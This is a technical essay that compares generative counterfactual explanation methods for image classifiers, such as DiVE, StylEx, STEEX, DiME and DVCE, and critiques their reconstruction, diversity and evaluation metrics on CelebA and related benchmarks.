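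Methods therefore look for the nearest image the generator can produce. The method in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) must find a latent code for the test image in a GAN before it can explain, for example, how to make the classifier read the image as an "8". One can find a code $z$ by minimising $\lVert x-G(z)\rVert$, which is another non-convex search. Joshi and colleagues instead point to BiGANs, which learn an encoder together with the generator. With either approach, the result may be a sharp photograph of someone who only resembles the woman in the original.

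Mode collapse can also make a generator leave out whole parts of the training data. If the generator never produces hats, the discriminator never rejects a badly drawn one, so training only weakly pushes the generator to start producing them. The counterfactual for a photo of a woman in a hat may then show her without it.

Rare combinations of attributes are hard to generate even when the generator can draw each attribute separately. Parafita and Vitrià examined Fader Networks and AttGAN, which edit facial attributes, and gave the example of a woman with a moustache. Adversarial training penalises such a face as unrealistic, so the network may fail to add the moustache, or it may remove features associated with women so that the moustache fits. In the second case the image no longer shows the same woman, and a user might wrongly conclude that the classifier had responded to her jaw or hair.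 AttGAN made this edit successfully, but its results got worse as the number of attributes rose.

Parafita and Vitrià also found that these networks are trained on two conflicting goals. They learn reconstruction by returning a photograph unchanged when given its existing attributes, and editing by producing a convincing new face when given new attributes. The results depended heavily on how the two goals were weighted, which Parafita and Vitrià think may be why quality dropped when a network edited a moustache, make-up and glasses together. They recommend applying the reconstruction loss only to factors that the edit should not change. In 2019, they knew of no generator that met all their requirements.

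### The comparison of 2021

Rodríguez and colleagues compared five versions of these methods on CelebA. The FIDs cover all successful counterfactuals, and "same person" is the share that passed face verification.

| Method | FID, smile | FID, age | Same person, smile | Same person, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGEM | 106.3 | 117.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| xGEM with DiVE's network design | 66.9 | 59.5 | 91.2% | 97.4% |
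| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 53.4 | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| DiVE without perceptual loss | 55.9 | 47.7 | not reported | not reported |
| DiVE | 29.4 | 33.8 | 97.3% | 98.2% |

Replacing xGEM's encoder and decoder lowered its smile FID by 39 points and raised face verification from zero to 91.2 per cent. The new decoder was a simplified version of BigGAN, a large GAN design, in which the latent code adjusts every normalisation layer instead of entering only at the start. The search procedure stayed the same, so much of the original method's failure must have come from a weak network, which a better VAE could correct.

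The two DiVE rows show the effect of the perceptual loss. The two versions differ only in how they learn to reconstruct faces, one by comparing pixels and the other by comparing features. Comparing features improved FID by 26.5 points on smiles and 13.9 on age. Without the perceptual loss, DiVE's FID would have been 20 points worse than Progressive Exaggeration's on smiles, but still better on age. This supports the explanation of blur in the fifty-fifty pixel example. However, FID also compares features from a trained network, so training a decoder on such features may improve FID more than it improves how the images look. The comparison also does not show whether the perceptual loss helped preserve identity, because the paper gives no face verification score for the version without it.

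The table also shows that more realistic images did not always preserve identity better. On smiles, xGEM with the better network kept the person recognisable more often than Progressive Exaggeration did, yet its FID was almost twice as high. xGEM's VAE tended to produce a soft picture of the right person, while Progressive Exaggeration's GAN tended to produce a more realistic picture of someone slightly different. For age edits, the gap in identity was 25 points. A single score for image quality would hide this difference, and someone choosing a generator should know which kind of damage matters more. For example, a sharp image with invented detail is of little use to a doctor looking for a faint shadow on an X-ray.

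### DiVE with a longer search

DiVE's scores were the best in the table, but they covered an unknown share of the faces. Rodríguez and colleagues stopped each search after 20 steps because, they said, more than 90 per cent of counterfactuals appear by then. But when Jeanneret and colleagues retested DiVE in 2022, the flip rate for smiles was 44.6 per cent at first and 92.0 per cent with 100 steps. If the first run used the published limit, 20 steps found only about half of the counterfactuals that 100 steps could find. Jeanneret and colleagues had retrained the classifiers with DiVE's public code, and differences from the original classifiers may explain some of the discrepancy.

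The longer search was costly:

| DiVE | Flip rate | FID | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, published | not reported (44.6% when recomputed) | 29.4 | 97.3% |
| Smile, 100 steps | 92.0% | 36.8 | 73.4% |
| Age, published | not reported | 33.8 | 98.2% |
| Age, 100 steps | 93.4% | 39.9 | 52.2% |

At 100 steps, DiVE lost its lead over Progressive Exaggeration on smiles, with an FID of 36.8 against 35.8 and a lower identity score. On age it kept its lead in FID, but almost half the successful edits no longer passed as the same person. Larger samples normally lower FID, so the additional successful edits should have lowered it if image quality had stayed the same.

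The reconstruction error cannot explain this deterioration, because it does not depend on the number of steps. The woman's $\hat x$ is the same after 20 steps as after 100, and only the second part of the decomposition grows. DiVE's reconstructions also seem to have been good enough to preserve identity for nearly all the faces that flipped early. The longer search added movement through the latent space, which changed other features along with the smile.

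A rough calculation shows how large that effect could be. Out of 100 faces, 44.6 flipped in the shorter search, and if these kept their published identity rate of 97.3 per cent in the longer search, 43.4 of them stayed recognisable. The longer search flipped 92.0 faces and left $92.0\times0.734$, or 67.5, recognisable, so the additional 47.4 successes contributed only 24.1. About half of these harder faces would then have turned into someone else. The true share may be lower, because the early successes probably changed further as well. DiVE continues until the classifier's output comes within a set margin of its target, so a face that had just crossed the boundary at step 20 could keep changing for another 80 steps.

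### Better GANs and what they required

Two methods from 2021 kept the latent space but improved the generator. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which builds on StyleGAN2. That GAN converts its code into a long list of "style" numbers that control successive layers, and single numbers in the list often correspond to single visible attributes. StylEx trains an encoder $E$ together with the generator, so that every photograph gets a code, and gives the generator the classifier's output $C(x)$ as an extra input. If $\hat x$ is the image rebuilt from both, training adds these terms to the usual GAN losses:

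$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_1+\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat x)+\lVert E(x)-E(\hat x)\rVert_1+\mathrm{KL}\big(C(\hat x)\,\Vert\,C(x)\big).$$

The first two terms penalise differences in pixels and in perceptual features, and the third penalises differences between the codes of the rebuilt and original images. The last penalises any change in the classifier's output, which addresses the part of the logit shift that comes from reconstruction. An ordinary encoder would drop a tiny lesion because encoding it barely reduces pixel error, but StylEx's last term penalises that omission if the classifier uses the lesion.

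An experiment with retinal photographs shows why it matters to include the classifier in the generator's training. The classifier detected diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the back of the eye. A generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy retinas, and changing up to ten style numbers did not flip the classification of any image. With the classifier included in training, the same procedure flipped all of them. The flip rate also rose from 58.2 to 91.2 per cent for sick and healthy leaves and from 18.9 to 66.7 per cent for species of wild cat, but only from 93.0 to 93.9 per cent for the perceived age of faces.

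The faces are the exception because age changes large parts of them, which a generator learns anyway. Studies that use only faces will therefore tend to underestimate how much a generator can miss. The experiment removed the extra input and the classifier loss together, so it does not show which of them preserved the lesions.

*Explaining in Style* reports no FID, which makes its images hard to compare with DiVE's. Its evidence of quality is a user study in which participants saw two animations of an attribute and then had to pick out another of the same attribute. They were right 98 per cent of the time for age and 93 per cent for cats and dogs. These results show that the edits were clear and consistent, but do not measure how well a face kept its identity.

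StylEx also needs a new generator for each classifier, with the classifier's gradients available throughout training. A faint adversarial pattern on a poor reconstruction could satisfy the last loss term as well as a properly drawn lesion, because either could restore the classifier's output. The top attributes for retinas and leaves matched known signs of disease, which is some reassurance that they were not such patterns.

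In *STEEX* (2021), Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues wanted to explain classifiers for larger and busier images. They argue that DiVE's β-TCVAE hardly scales beyond small, centred pictures, and that Progressive Exaggeration does not suit scenes with many small objects. Their generator takes a segmentation map, which labels every pixel as road, car, skin, hair and so on, as well as one latent code for each kind of region. The map $S$ stays fixed while the search changes the codes:

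$$\min_z\;-\log p_k\big(G(S,z)\big)+\lambda\sum_c\lVert z_c-z_c^{0}\rVert^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for the target class and $z_c^0$ the original code for region type $c$. The outline of the jaw or the position of a car no longer has to fit into a short code, so compression cannot lose it. A user can also let the search change only the traffic lights, say, and keep every other code as it was.

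This allowed Jacob and colleagues to edit faces at 256 by 256 pixels and driving scenes at 512 by 256, which is four and eight times as many pixels as in the CelebA comparison. They describe their smile edits as plausible and easy to trace, with most of the changes around the mouth. But the distance term applies only to codes, so it ignores reconstruction error. They rely on training the encoder and generator together to keep that error small.

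Producing the segmentation maps requires a lot of annotated data. For the driving scenes, a separate network was trained on 10,000 images annotated with 20 classes, and for the faces, on 28,000 portraits annotated with 19. If that network misses a distant traffic light, the generator will probably replace it with sky. There is also only one code per class, so all the cars in a scene share it, and a red car and a white one may not both keep their colours.

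Fixing the layout also restricts the explanations. Jacob and colleagues mention that a new pedestrian could make a driving classifier choose "stop", but their method is designed not to add one. They chose this limit to spare users a long list of possible changes. In a portrait, the search can add teeth or creases but should not be able to move the outline of the lips, which makes up much of a smile.

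## Why early searches returned one explanation, usually the obvious one

Even if a generator could reproduce every detail of a face, each search would still give the developer only one edited photograph. If that photograph only adds a smile, the developer of a smile classifier learns little. Rodríguez and colleagues use the term "trivial counterfactuals" for edits that flip the label by exaggerating or removing the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. For example, a classifier may label a smiling face "not smiling". Widening the smile may correct the label, but it does not explain the mistake. If changing the person's skin colour corrects it, the developer has found a racial bias.

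Repetitive results can come from the generator or from the search. Either no code produces a certain kind of image, such as a face in sunglasses, or suitable codes exist but the search never reaches them. To tell which, a developer can encode and decode photographs of people in sunglasses. If the sunglasses are missing from the output, the encoder or the generator has lost them. If they are still there, the generator can produce them, so the problem is in the search.

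### One starting code and one path

The basic latent search starts at the code of the original photograph and follows the gradient downhill. No step is random, so running it twice gives the same edit.

Random starting points help only if they are far enough apart to lead to different local minima. DiVE starts its searches from small random shifts, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each of the 128 numbers in the code. Two such shifts lie about 0.16 apart. If both searches then move the code by 2 units in the same direction, the finished edits differ in direction by less than 5 degrees. DiVE therefore needs another way to make its searches diverge.

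A trained editing network has the same limitation. Progressive Exaggeration's series shows one kind of change at several strengths. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how some conditional GANs also take random noise as an input. These networks could in principle return several edits, but they can learn to ignore the noise unless the training loss rewards variety.

Progressive Exaggeration's training also favours the obvious edit. Its discriminator scores how much an image looks like a real photograph from the requested range of classifier probabilities. If the smile classifier is reasonably accurate, nearly everyone in the photographs it rates above 90 per cent is smiling. An unsmiling face with lipstick would be unusual among them, so the discriminator will tend to give it a low score even if the classifier labels it "smiling".

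### The shortest route usually adds a smile

The distance term also favours trivial counterfactuals. Suppose that near the woman's code, the logit for "smiling" is linear:

$$s=s_0+\sum_j a_j\delta_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change in the $j$-th number of the code and $a_j$ is its effect on the logit. One unit of smile adds 2 to the logit, one unit of lipstick adds 0.8, and one unit of lighter hair adds 0.5. The search has to raise the logit by 4.

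| Edit | Smile | Lipstick | Hair | L1 length | Share of the rise due to the smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest by L1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Shortest by L2 | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Lipstick only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Hair only | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0% |

L1 concentrates the edit and L2 spreads it out, as in a search over pixels, but even with L2 the smile accounts for most of the change in the classifier's output. The classifier's response to lipstick is a real fault, but the L1 search never reveals it, and the L2 search changes the lipstick and the smile together.

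The lipstick-only edit is also hard to produce. A VAE's training keeps most code numbers within about 2 units of zero, so a shift of 5 moves the code well outside the range the decoder has learned. If the photograph needed a rise of only 1, a shift of 1.25 would be enough. Non-trivial counterfactuals should therefore be easiest to find for photographs close to the classifier's boundary.

An experiment with a deliberately biased classifier fits this account. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a version of CelebA in which the men smile and the women do not, so gender predicts the label as well as the smile does. They then used an oracle to measure how often the counterfactuals changed a person's apparent gender.

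| Classifier and target class | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, "smiling" | 12% | 29% | 22% |
| Biased, "not smiling" | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| Unbiased, "smiling" | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| Unbiased, "not smiling" | 8% | 15% | 7% |

xGEM+ is xGEM with DiVE's network design. All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier, but most of their edits left it alone. Changing someone's apparent gender alters far more of the face than raising the corners of the mouth does, so a search that penalises distance has a reason to avoid it. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate the classifier's real bias from the difference in its accuracy between men and women, which gives 0.75 for smiling and 0.67 for not smiling. These figures are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table, because a classifier can depend heavily on gender and still respond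 to a smile in most photographs.

### Images the generator cannot draw

A better search cannot find an image that the generator cannot produce. If a GAN never learned to draw hats, neither random restarts nor a different distance measure would reveal that a classifier relies on them. Kirilenko and colleagues list mode collapse among the reasons why GAN-based counterfactuals lack diversity. In 2022, Jeanneret and colleagues cited diffusion models' broader coverage of the training images as one reason to use them instead of GANs.

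The generator does not need to be trained on every class, though. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with Synbols, a program that draws characters in many fonts. They trained DiVE's autoencoder on 32 characters and used it to explain a classifier for 16 others. Each of the 16 had its own set of similar-looking fonts, so the classifier could exploit a spurious correlation between font and character. DiVE still found edits that changed the classifier's answer but, according to the oracle, not the character. The test was mild because the two sets of characters share many shapes. For example, the autoencoder was trained on "ò" and "î" before it had to draw "ó" and "ï".

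### How DiVE searches for several explanations

DiVE looks for $n$ edits of the same photograph at once. It encodes the photograph as $z$, adds a different shift $\delta_i$ for each edit and decodes the result, $x'_i=G(z+\delta_i)$. The disentangled autoencoder (the β-TCVAE) and the classifier stay fixed, and the search changes only the shifts, to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{CF}}(\delta_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{prox}}(\delta_i)+\alpha L_{\text{div}}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n).$$

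The weights $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set how much proximity and diversity count against changing the classifier's output.

The counterfactual loss is the cross-entropy between the requested probability $t$ and the classifier's probability $p_i$ for the edited image:

$$L_{\text{CF}}(\delta_i)=-\big[t\log p_i+(1-t)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

Rodríguez and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, so minimising it would push the probability away from the target. The algorithm in their supplement adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. That would correct the direction for this loss but also make the search increase the other two losses.

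The proximity loss is

$$L_{\text{prox}}(\delta_i)=\lVert x-x'_i\rVert_1+\gamma\lVert\delta_i\rVert_1.$$

Its first term penalises changes to the pixels. The second penalises the L1 length of the shift, so that each edit changes few of the code's numbers. As the lipstick example shows, this penalty also favours the attribute with the strongest effect.

The diversity loss compares the directions of the shifts:

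$$L_{\text{div}}=\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\delta_i^\top\delta_j}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta_j\rVert}\right)^2}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two shifts. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Because the loss squares this similarity, the loss for two edits is about 1.41 when their shifts point the same way or in opposite directions, and 0 when they are perpendicular.

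### Two perpendicular edits that both add a smile

Perpendicular shifts can still produce the same explanation. Suppose the woman's code has four numbers that matter. The first raises the corners of her mouth and the second parts her lips, and each adds 2 to the logit per unit. The third adds lipstick, with an effect of 0.8, and the fourth lightens her hair, with an effect of 0.5. Consider these two shifts:

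$$\delta_1=(2,0,0,0),\qquad \delta_2=(0,2,0,0).$$

Each edit raises the logit by 4, and the cosine similarity between the two edits is 0, so the diversity loss is also 0. But both add a smile, one with closed lips and one with parted lips.

A more useful pair would replace the second shift with $(0,0,5,0)$, which adds only lipstick. Its diversity loss is also 0, but the combined L1 length of its shifts is 7 instead of 4, so the penalty on the shifts favours the two smiles. Rodríguez and colleagues recognise this problem and note that it may take several latent variables to represent all the variations of a smile.

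### Blocking the most influential numbers

To avoid trivial edits, DiVE first measures how strongly each number in the code affects the classifier. It uses the Fisher information matrix

$$F=\text{average of }\nabla_z\ln p(y|z)\,\nabla_z\ln p(y|z)^\top$$

over the images, their possible codes and the two labels $y$. For a yes-or-no classifier with logit $s$ and probability $p$, averaging over the labels simplifies this to

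$$F=\text{average of }p(1-p)\,\nabla_z s\,\nabla_z s^\top.$$

Each diagonal entry is therefore an average squared effect on the logit. In the four-number example, the entry for each smile number is 6.25 times the entry for lipstick. The factor $p(1-p)$ gives more weight to photographs on which the classifier is uncertain. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent.

The simpler version, DiVE-Fisher, sorts the numbers by influence and cuts the list into equal chunks, one for each explanation. With two explanations, the first can change only the two smile numbers, and the second can change only lipstick or hair. With four explanations, each chunk has one number, so two explanations could again add only a smile.

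Rodríguez and colleagues define the role of chunks differently in the main paper and the supplement. In the main paper, explanation $i$ may change only chunk $i$. The formula in the supplement freezes chunk $i$ and leaves the rest free. With eight explanations, only one can use the most influential chunk under the main paper's rule, but seven can under the supplement's.

DiVE-FisherSpectral uses the whole matrix to group the numbers. The entry $F_{jk}$ is large and positive if numbers $j$ and $k$ tend to move the logit in the same direction on the same photographs. Spectral clustering treats these entries as link strengths and forms groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Each explanation then gets a mask $m_i$ that is 1 for the numbers in its group and 0 for the rest, and the shift becomes $\delta_i\odot m_i$. If the clustering puts both smile numbers in one group,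 only one explanation can change them. Since no number belongs to two groups, the masked shifts are always perpendicular, so this version does not need the diversity loss.

The clustering works only if different attributes matter on different faces. If the four effects are the same for every photograph, each link is proportional to the product of two effects. Lipstick is then linked more strongly to either smile number ($0.8\times2=1.6$) than to hair ($0.8\times0.5=0.4$), and the matrix contains no separate groups. If the smile numbers affect the logit only on one half of the faces and lipstick only on the other half, the links between them are zero and the clustering can separate them.

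Rodríguez and colleagues accept that one explanation per group may miss something important. A user can ask for more groups or for several explanations from each.

### The share of non-trivial explanations

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier that recognises the CelebA attribute "Young".

| Method | Non-trivial explanations | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.12% | 3.74 |
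| xGEM+ | 18.56% | 6.92 |
| xGEM+ with a disentangled code | 34.62% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.51% | 4.81 |
| DiVE-Fisher | 42.99% | 4.82 |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | 51.07% | 4.58 |

Progressive Exaggeration changed the fewest attributes and had by far the lowest non-trivial rate. An edit that changes only the perceived age is very sparse but trivial, so a low attribute count does not show that an explanation is useful.

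Disentangling the code raised the rate by 16 points with the same search. DiVE's losses and the spectral masks together added another 16. The code and the search seem to have contributed about equally, although DiVE may also have used a differently trained decoder.

Sorting the code by influence and cutting it into chunks did not help in this test. That would make sense if the experiment followed the formula in the supplement, because nearly every explanation could then still change the most influential numbers.

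An explanation is non-trivial if the classifier and a second network, the oracle, label the edited image differently. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a smiling face "smiling", and the edit adds sunglasses. If the classifier then labels the image "not smiling" but the oracle still labels it "smiling", the edit has exposed a weakness in the classifier. An edit that removes the smile is trivial because both networks should label the result "not smiling".

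This rule works less well for photographs that the classifier gets wrong from the start, which made up half of the 320 photographs in the main benchmark.

| Smiling face | Edit | Classifier | Oracle | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | Sunglasses added | Not smiling | Smiling | Non-trivial |
| Correctly labelled | Smile removed | Not smiling | Not smiling | Trivial |
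| Mislabelled because of sunglasses | Sunglasses removed | Smiling | Smiling | Trivial |
| Mislabelled because of sunglasses | None | Not smiling | Smiling | Non-trivial, unless a separate check requires a flip |

Rodríguez and colleagues introduce their paper with the example in the third row, but it would count as a failure under their rule as written.

Adversarial examples also pass the test. The invisible pattern that flipped the linear smile classifier would leave the oracle's prediction unchanged, so it would count as non-trivial. It would also score well on the benchmark's other measure, the similarity of the oracle's features before and after the edit. DiVE's decoder makes such patterns less likely but does not rule them out, and blocking the most influential numbers may push the search towards stranger ones. Any damage to the face that changes the prediction of only one of the two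 networks would also count in DiVE's favour.

The results of a human study were less impressive. Rodríguez and colleagues showed 20 people valid counterfactuals made from 160 photographs and asked them whether the main attribute was present. They counted an edit as non-trivial if the person disagreed with the classifier.

| Method | Non-trivial according to people | Correlation between people and oracle |
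|---|---|---|
| xGEM+ | 38.37% | 0.37 |
| DiVE | 38.65% | 0.25 |
| DiVE with random masks | 38.89% | 0.24 |
| DiVE-Fisher | 40.56% | 0.17 |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | 41.90% | 0.23 |

The order supports DiVE, but the gap between xGEM+ and the spectral version is only 3.5 points, compared with 32.5 in the oracle's test on "Young". The reported percentages and significance levels fit about 160 to 180 judgements per method, which would give the gap a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. The correlations are statistically significant but weak, and a correlation of 0.25 means that the oracle's answers account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The human study does not directly contradict the 51 per cent, because the two tests cover different photographs and attributes, but it suggests that the oracle's figures overstate DiVE's improvement over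 a plain latent search.

### Five runs per photograph

In 2022, Jeanneret and colleagues used LPIPS to compare the diversity of explanations from DiVE and from DiME, their diffusion method, over five runs per photograph. DiVE scored 0.044, its spectral version 0.086 and DiME 0.213. DiME's variety comes from the random noise it adds at each step, as it has no loss that rewards diversity.

The comparison used only a small part of the validation set. The measure includes failed attempts, but these probably had little effect on DiME's score, because each of its five runs flipped between 97.6 and 98.2 per cent of the labels. A more serious problem is that LPIPS also counts changes to the hair or background. DiME generates new fine texture each time, whereas DiVE's VAE smooths much of it away, which makes DiVE's images look alike regardless of the edits.

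DiVE may also be at a disadvantage if the scores compare separate runs. Its diversity loss acts among the explanations within a single run (eight in this comparison), so a second run could return the same eight.

The two versions of DiVE can be compared more directly, since both use the same kind of autoencoder. The masks almost doubled the score, which suggests that they spread the edits across more of the face. But a search that cannot use the strongest numbers has to change the others more, as in the lipstick example, and larger edits also raise LPIPS.

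Bender and colleagues later measured variety by attributes instead. They made two counterfactuals per photograph, used a separate network to measure how each one changed the 40 CelebA attributes, and subtracted the cosine similarity of the two sets of changes from 1. A score of 100 per cent means that the two sets are unrelated. DiME scored 42.4 per cent for smiles and 51.9 per cent for blond hair. The smile score means a cosine similarity of 0.58, so two DiME edits that look different still change many of the same attributes in similar ways.

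Bender and colleagues note that DiME and similar methods can produce a different explanation only if they are rerun with a new random seed. Their own method blocks changes it has already used, but it generally found only one or two distinct counterfactuals per photograph. If that holds more widely, many sets of eight explanations will contain repeats or edits that explain little.

### The risk of hiding the main reason

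Blocking the most influential numbers could hide what the classifier relies on most. Rodríguez and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that those numbers are likely to relate to the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. A developer who already knows that a smile classifier responds to smiles would rather learn that it also responds to lipstick.

But the Fisher matrix measures influence, and the most influential attribute may be the fault the developer is looking for. Suppose a smile classifier relies mainly on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, because most smiling faces in its training data had one. The tag would rank first, so a search that blocked the top group would hide it. The search might return lipstick instead, and the developer could spend weeks correcting a minor problem.

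DiVE's spectral version can avoid omitting the classifier's main reason, because it produces an explanation for every group, including the most influential one. The main reason is lost only if someone discards that explanation as trivial. The benchmark encourages discarding it, since an added smile counts as a failure even when the classifier relies mostly on the smile.

Bender and colleagues reward the opposite behaviour. They measure how often counterfactuals change the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions, relative to how often it really dominates. In one test, they trained a classifier on images of a small square against a plain background. The brightness of the square was supposed to determine the class, but the classifier relied on the background. DiME scored 0 per cent and ACE 36.7 per cent. These scores describe a minority of the images, because DiME flipped only 31.9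 per cent of the labels and ACE only 3.4 per cent. They still show that a search can miss the main reason even when no mask blocks influential features.

A developer should therefore see the unrestricted counterfactual first, then the masked ones in order of influence, each with the distance it had to move. In the lipstick example, the smile edit would appear with a distance of 2 and the lipstick edit with a distance of 5. The developer could then see that the classifier responds to lipstick but depends much more on the smile. Someone contesting a single decision needs the smile edit most, and should not receive only the lipstick edit just because a benchmark scores it as more valuable.

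## Replacing the generator with a diffusion model

If compression destroyed the hands, hats and backgrounds in early counterfactuals, a method that doesn't compress the photograph into a short code should keep them. Diffusion models made it possible to test this, because they work on noisy images with as many pixels as the original. In 2022, Jeanneret and colleagues, who believed they were the first to use a diffusion model for counterfactuals, compared their method, DiME, with DiVE on CelebA faces.

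### DiME step by step

DiME uses a diffusion model that Jeanneret and colleagues trained on CelebA photographs without labels. The model learned to remove noise in 500 steps, which they shortened to 200 for editing. To make the unsmiling woman smile, the method works as follows:

1. Add noise to her photograph up to step 60 of 200.
2. Run the classifier on a clean image and compute the gradient of the loss. The first clean image is the original photograph.
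3. Take one denoising step, shifted in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. From the slightly less noisy image, run the diffusion model without guidance all the way to step 0. This gives the classifier a new clean image.
5. Return to item 2 and repeat until no noise is left.
6. If the label has not flipped, start again with stronger guidance.

In item 3, the diffusion model supplies an average next image $\mu(x_t)$ and a variance $\Sigma(x_t)$, and DiME draws the next image from

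$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\nabla_{x_t}L,\ \Sigma(x_t)\big).$$

The loss $L$ combines the negative logit of the target class, a perceptual distance from the original, and a small penalty on pixel changes. The logit does not saturate, so the search does not stall when the classifier is confident.

Item 4 is there because the classifier was trained only on clean photographs. To check that it was necessary, Jeanneret and colleagues tested a version that ran the classifier directly on the noisy image. It flipped 19.7 per cent of labels, compared with 97.9 per cent for DiME. Adding and removing noise without guidance flipped 8.6 per cent, so the noisy gradients had very little effect. Another version, which always used the gradient at the original photograph, flipped 70.0 per cent, but its FID was almost twice DiME's.

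Generating the clean images also makes DiME slow. Step $t$ needs one guided call to the network and $t-1$ unguided ones, so an edit takes $1+2+\dots+60=1{,}830$ calls (the paper reports about 1,800). A face that needs all three guidance strengths takes three times as many.

### A shortcut for the gradient

The classifier's gradient refers to the clean image $\hat x_t$, but DiME has to adjust the noisy image $x_t$. The exact chain rule would carry the gradient back through up to 59 network calls, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead rearrange the formula for adding noise:

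$$\hat x_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

If the noise $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, a change in $x_t$ changes $\hat x_t$ by the same amount divided by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so

$$\nabla_{x_t}L\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\nabla_{\hat x_t}L.$$

DiME's shortcut replaces the generator's Jacobian with a single number. In a latent search, the Jacobian removes the parts of the classifier's gradient that the generator cannot produce. The shortcut keeps them all, including any invisible adversarial pattern, and relies on later denoising steps to remove them. Jeanneret and colleagues found that with too much guidance, the gradient adds noise that the diffusion model does not detect and instead turns into visible artefacts. They note that these artefacts may coincide with patterns that affect the classifier.

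### What survives the noise

Adding noise also destroys information, though not the same information that a short code discards. If $\bar\alpha_t$ has fallen to 0.4 at the starting step, the noisy image is 0.63 times the photograph plus 0.77 times random noise. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, which doubles every difference between them.

An earring that changes 100 numbers by 0.5 on the old scale has an L2 length of 10 on the new one, which shrinks to 6.3. Random noise in the same direction has a typical size of 0.77, so the earring is still about eight times as large as the noise, however few people wear one. A fine strand of hair that changes six numbers by 0.2 on the old scale shrinks to a length of 0.62, so the noise hides it and the model has to generate a new strand.

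This fits what Jeanneret and colleagues saw. DiME kept more fine detail than DiVE, but it did not reproduce the exact shape of pendants and hands. They also varied the starting step:

| Starting step | Flip rate | FID | Average pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 20.2 | 0.0406 |
| 60 | 97.9% | 20.9 | 0.0430 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 23.2 | 0.0479 |

These FIDs are much higher than DiME's main results because they come from a small set of photographs. Every row uses the same diffusion model, and the images get worse as the noise increases. This supports the diagnosis that images lose detail because noise removes information, although stronger edits probably contribute too.

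The run without guidance changed pixels by 0.0492 on average, more than DiME, whose loss pulls the image back towards the original. That average covers only the 8.6 per cent of faces whose classification happened to flip, and those may have changed more than the others. Even so, much of the difference between a photograph and its DiME counterfactual probably comes from redrawing the face rather than from the classifier's guidance.

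### The scores on CelebA

DiME's FID was 3.17 for smiles and 4.15 for the attribute "Young", compared with 29.4 and 33.8 in DiVE's published results. DiME's flip rates were 97.6 and 98.9 per cent. Its face verification scores were 98.3 per cent for smiles and 95.3 per cent for age. The verification score for age was the only one of six scores on which DiME was not the best. DiVE scored higher, but on an unknown share of the faces. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that age edits are harder because the classifier's gradient spreads over the whole face.

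DiME's FID is about one-ninth of DiVE's. That difference is too large to dismiss, but the switch to a diffusion model may not explain all of it. DiME also starts from a partly noised photograph and keeps much of the original, which FID rewards.

The last of these cannot explain the whole gap. On the stricter split FID, which Jeanneret and colleagues reported in 2023, DiME scored 4.89 on smiles and 5.89 on age, still far below DiVE's ordinary FIDs.

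It is much less clear that the improvement required a diffusion model. STEEX, which keeps the layout of the face in a segmentation map and uses no diffusion, had FIDs of 10.2 and 11.8 on CelebA. On the larger CelebA-HQ images, its smile edits had an FID of 21.9 against 18.1 for DiME, and they kept the person recognisable slightly more often (97.6 against 96.7 per cent). DiME's settings came from the smaller images, and it flipped only 41 per cent of CelebA-HQ labels until Jeanneret and colleagues strengthened the guidance. Better tuning might have widened its lead in FID. Still, an older kind of generator came close once the layout no longer had to fit into a short code, so preserving information seems to matter at least as much as the type of model.

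### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

A short code loses detail, but it also blocks much of the adversarial noise. A diffusion model that works on every pixel needs another way to block it. For ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Augustin and colleagues found that guidance produced tiny changes resembling adversarial examples, even when the classifier received a denoised image.

Their method, DVCE, starts halfway through a 200-step process. At each step, it estimates the clean image from one prediction of the noise instead of denoising all the way as DiME does, so it needs roughly 100 network calls. Before combining the classifier's gradient with the gradient of the distance, DVCE scales each to a fixed length. This let Augustin and colleagues use the same weights for every image and classifier.

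To deal with adversarial gradients, DVCE adds a robust helper classifier. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ the helper's gradient. If the angle between them is more than 30 degrees, DVCE replaces $w$ with a vector in the direction

$$u=\cos30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. The possible directions within 30 degrees of $v$ form a cone, so the paper calls this a cone projection. A small step along $u$ raises the target score of the classifier under study, because $u$ is less than 90 degrees from $v$. (The printed formula would reverse the step if the two gradients were more than 120 degrees apart, but gradients with so many dimensions are unlikely to oppose each other that strongly.)

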